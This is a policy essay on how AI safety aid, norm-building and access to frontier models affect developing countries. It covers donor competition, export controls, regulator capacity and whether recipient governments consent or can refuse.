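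The drafters did more than translate a European text, so adaptation can answer the complaint that exported norms ignore local concerns. It does much less about the power imbalance with AI companies, because a government with its own list of risks still buys from the same few companies. To address that imbalance, the government needs labour inspectors, as well as lawyers who can negotiate a cloud contract. Donors could pay for both, and the governments of countries where AI companies are based could set standards for the data-labelling work those companies outsource.

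The claim that safety aid crowds out local concerns is harder to support. Safety receives a small share of the money, and foreign funders paid for an African safety agenda that gives a lot of space to waste, water and foreign control. Tech Policy Press' *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance* argues more modestly that the risks that matter to developing countries should get equal weight. Withholding aid wouldn't end dependence either. Participants in discussions that ITU summarised feared that developing countries would be locked into dependence without help closing their capacity gaps.

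### Development first

Many governments in the global South, and China's government, begin with the question of access to AI. Chen (2026) reports in *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* that delegates in Shanghai warned a fragmented AI world could isolate emerging markets and concentrate advanced computing in rich economies. Munga (2026) writes in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* that the practical questions for African developers choosing a model are affordability, access and agency.

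Cai and Guan make the argument most fully. They argue that most countries of the global South have more pressing uses for their staff than the catastrophic risks of models they do not possess. These countries need warning systems for farmers, public health tools, education and digital identity. Cai and Guan warn that if governments regulate before they have electricity, data and trained people, "rules outpace capability" and officials end up doing paperwork. They call safety indispensable, but want a separate summit on AI capability and development, held in parallel with the safety summits, and simpler rules that governments can build on in stages. The South Centre's *AI and the Global South* (2026) also calls for flexible policies that combine safeguards with innovation.

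There is little evidence so far that safety rules have held developing countries back. *Examining AI in Low and Middle-Income Countries* (Okolo 2024) identifies more basic obstacles. Only about half the people in sub-Saharan Africa have electricity, and 27 percent of people in low-income countries use the internet. Some 2.5 billion people live in countries where a cheap smartphone costs around a quarter of a household's monthly income. Few of these countries have a binding AI law, so such laws can hardly be the reason adoption is low.

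Rules could still become a barrier later. Diplomats and experts at a February 2026 meeting, summarised in the United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026), warned that complex compliance regimes could exclude start-ups and other small firms. A five-person company in Kampala, for example, might not survive paying for a $20,000 audit that Microsoft could easily afford.

The same participants also thought that trust helps people adopt AI. This is plausible, since a 2021 poll cited by Anthony and colleagues found that distrust of AI was highest in lower-income countries. But the poll doesn't show that safety rules would reduce the distrust. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* argues that governments short of money can still adopt AI by improving governance. But by governance it means the general conditions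 for business, so it supports safety rules only indirectly.

Suppliers and their home governments have put up much clearer barriers. In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic decided that its Claude Mythos Preview model was too risky to release publicly because of its hacking ability. It gave access only to selected organisations for defensive work, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South's AI Governance Dilemma* (2026). A government outside that group could not use the model to find security flaws in its own networks.

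On 12 June the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, went further and ordered Anthropic to stop supplying two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals anywhere. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that officials feared that military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia would use them. By the next day, Anthropic had switched off both models for all customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Fox Business's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick later withdrew the controls.

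Developing countries are therefore right that other people's worries about AI can cut off their access. But the order came from Washington, rested on national security, and affected rich countries too. It gives no reason to think that a ministry in Lusaka would lose access by testing its own chatbots. That same month, G7 leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" access to American models, according to *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026). If access came to depend on trust, a country that could show it kept models secure might even have a better claim to it. Donors would then also have a powerful new condition to attach to their help.

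### Who can actually make frontier AI safer?

The June order strongly supports the view that safety aid is aimed at the wrong governments. A single letter took two of the world's most advanced models offline in about a day, which no amount of model legislation in aid-receiving countries could have done. Blomquist and colleagues accept that AI safety needs broad cooperation but warn that calling it everyone's responsibility may dilute the responsibility of leading developers and the states that host them.

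On this view, aid should give recipients a voice and the ability to test what they buy. Cai and Guan want developing countries to be able to evaluate models, regulate purchasing, build datasets and get computing power, and they regard seats at conferences as a poor substitute. They propose that every least developed country have three to five certified technical regulators within three years. With 40-odd such countries, that would be at most about 200 people, costing roughly $6 million a year at $30,000 each. Cai and Guan also want every region to have a shared computing centre with at least 10,000 high-end chips. The chips for one centre would cost about $250 million, which is as much as Ghana has promised for its computing centre and would pay all the regulators for about 40 years.

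It is harder for aid to give developing countries a say in the norms. They have the most say in the UN General Assembly, whose resolutions are not binding, and the least in the technical bodies that write standards. Participants at the United Nations Foundation's meeting called these standards a "hidden power". Paying for engineers to sit on standards committees for several years might therefore achieve more than sending another delegation to a summit. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) proposes a common method for testing frontier models as one result of the UN's new dialogue on AI. Governments could also help shape any such method.

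Officials who find a dangerous fault through testing still need the authority to stop the purchase, so a country needs at least a short purchasing rule. Five testers in Lesotho are also unlikely to change how an American company trains its models, because Lesotho is a tiny market. Several governments buying together would have a better chance, which is why Cai and Guan suggest regional purchasing agreements.

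Some donors may worry that sharing safety methods also spreads dangerous capabilities. Blomquist and colleagues take this concern seriously for alignment research and for evaluations that require sophisticated AI. They think other safety work, such as test protocols, audits, monitoring tools and incident reporting, can be separated more cleanly from those capabilities. Most of what a ministry needs is work of this second kind.

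An aid agency could easily use this argument as an excuse to do less. Governments that host frontier developers have to regulate them, but a Kenyan hospital would still need help checking whether its chatbot understands Kiswahili.

### When donors compete

Recipients now have more suppliers to choose from. Dhanani (2026), in *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary*, names China, India and the Gulf states among them. A government can use one offer to get a better price from another supplier, or turn down a programme whose conditions it dislikes.

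A second supplier also protects a state if the first becomes unavailable. The Straits Times' *For South-east Asia, the AI race is about access, not supremacy* (2026) argues that South-East Asia needs technology that is locally relevant, politically accessible and continuously available. A ministry that had built a service on Fable 5 would have lost it overnight in June, but an open model running on the ministry's own computers would have kept working.

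Cai and Guan say that countries commonly combine a data law modelled on the EU's, American cloud services, Chinese or multilateral infrastructure and UNESCO's ethical principles. Each choice may be sensible, but the rules attached to them may conflict, and the trouble tends to start after the contracts are signed. Suppose a health ministry buys a chatbot under this mix of rules. Its data law may restrict sending records abroad, while the cloud provider stores them in another country. The model may have a Chinese certificate that covers political content but not medical mistakes. UNESCO's principles call for an impact assessment, which neither supplier has done. The ministry's few specialists have to sort this out, and no donor pays for their time.

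Competition among donors may also weaken safety. A donor that insists on testing before launch could lose the contract to one that promises faster delivery. Donors that require useless paperwork could also lose contracts, but that would do little harm.

Governments can keep much of the choice and reduce the confusion by accepting one another's test results. Cai and Guan would start with health, education, farming, climate adaptation, digital identity and cross-border payments. They also want contracts to guarantee that a government can move its data, read the model's documentation, train local engineers and change supplier. Their advice comes from a university in Shanghai, and it is more credible because they would apply these clauses to Chinese suppliers as well as Western ones.

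### Consent, authorship and the right to refuse

The most common defence of norm-building aid is that the recipient consented to it, which is fairly easy to check. Rwanda's ministry, for example, asked for help with an AI policy. But a government's consent is not the same as its people's. Tombe and Kilungu (2026), in *Priorities for Africa*, describe how young Kenyans protesting against a tax bill in June 2024 used a chatbot to explain the 300-page bill and AI translation to reach people in many languages. Networks of accounts, many created in those weeks, pushed pro-government hashtags with AI-generated pictures, which Tombe and Kilungu treat as manipulation by the state. The government also ordered an internet shutdown.

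A donor that trained such a government to fight AI disinformation would have official consent, but the training might help officials target protesters, much as police elsewhere have used cybercrime laws against journalists. Podar and colleagues appeal to the principle of "nothing about us without us", which, applied properly, would mean consulting the protesters as well as the government.

Disclosing who wrote a policy helps the public question it. The United Nations Foundation's participants wanted clear rules on authorship and review for the UN's scientific panel on AI, and national strategies should have them too. A strategy could state who drafted each chapter, who paid them and what the government changed. This would cost almost nothing, and a member of parliament could then ask why a consultant's paragraph appears in two countries' policies. But opponents may dismiss a good rule as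 foreign, which gives ministers a reason to keep their advisers' names out of it. Disclosure also does not change the balance of power, since citizens may know exactly who wrote a policy and still be unable to change it.

The right to refuse is the hardest of the three to fake. Donors can ask whether a government could decline the safety course and still receive the computing power, or dismiss an adviser without losing the rest of the grant. UNESCO's assessment does well on this test because governments are free to ignore its recommendations. A grant that pays out only after parliament passes a particular law does badly, even if the minister signed the agreement willingly. The right means little to a very poor country if refusing would mean losing aid it needs.

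A recipient government's right to refuse AI safety norms should have limits. If it tolerates AI-assisted fraud against people in other countries, those countries can fairly press it to act. A treaty is better for this than a grant condition because it also binds the donors. The case for refusal is much stronger when the harm stays within the recipient country, as it does with most public-service chatbots and welfare systems.

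Donors could find out how much their own priorities are driving demand by letting governments choose among several kinds of aid with the same budget. The options might include a course on testing AI, training for labour inspectors, a dataset in a local language or lawyers to renegotiate a cloud contract. If few governments chose the testing course, its supporters would know they still had to persuade governments of its value.
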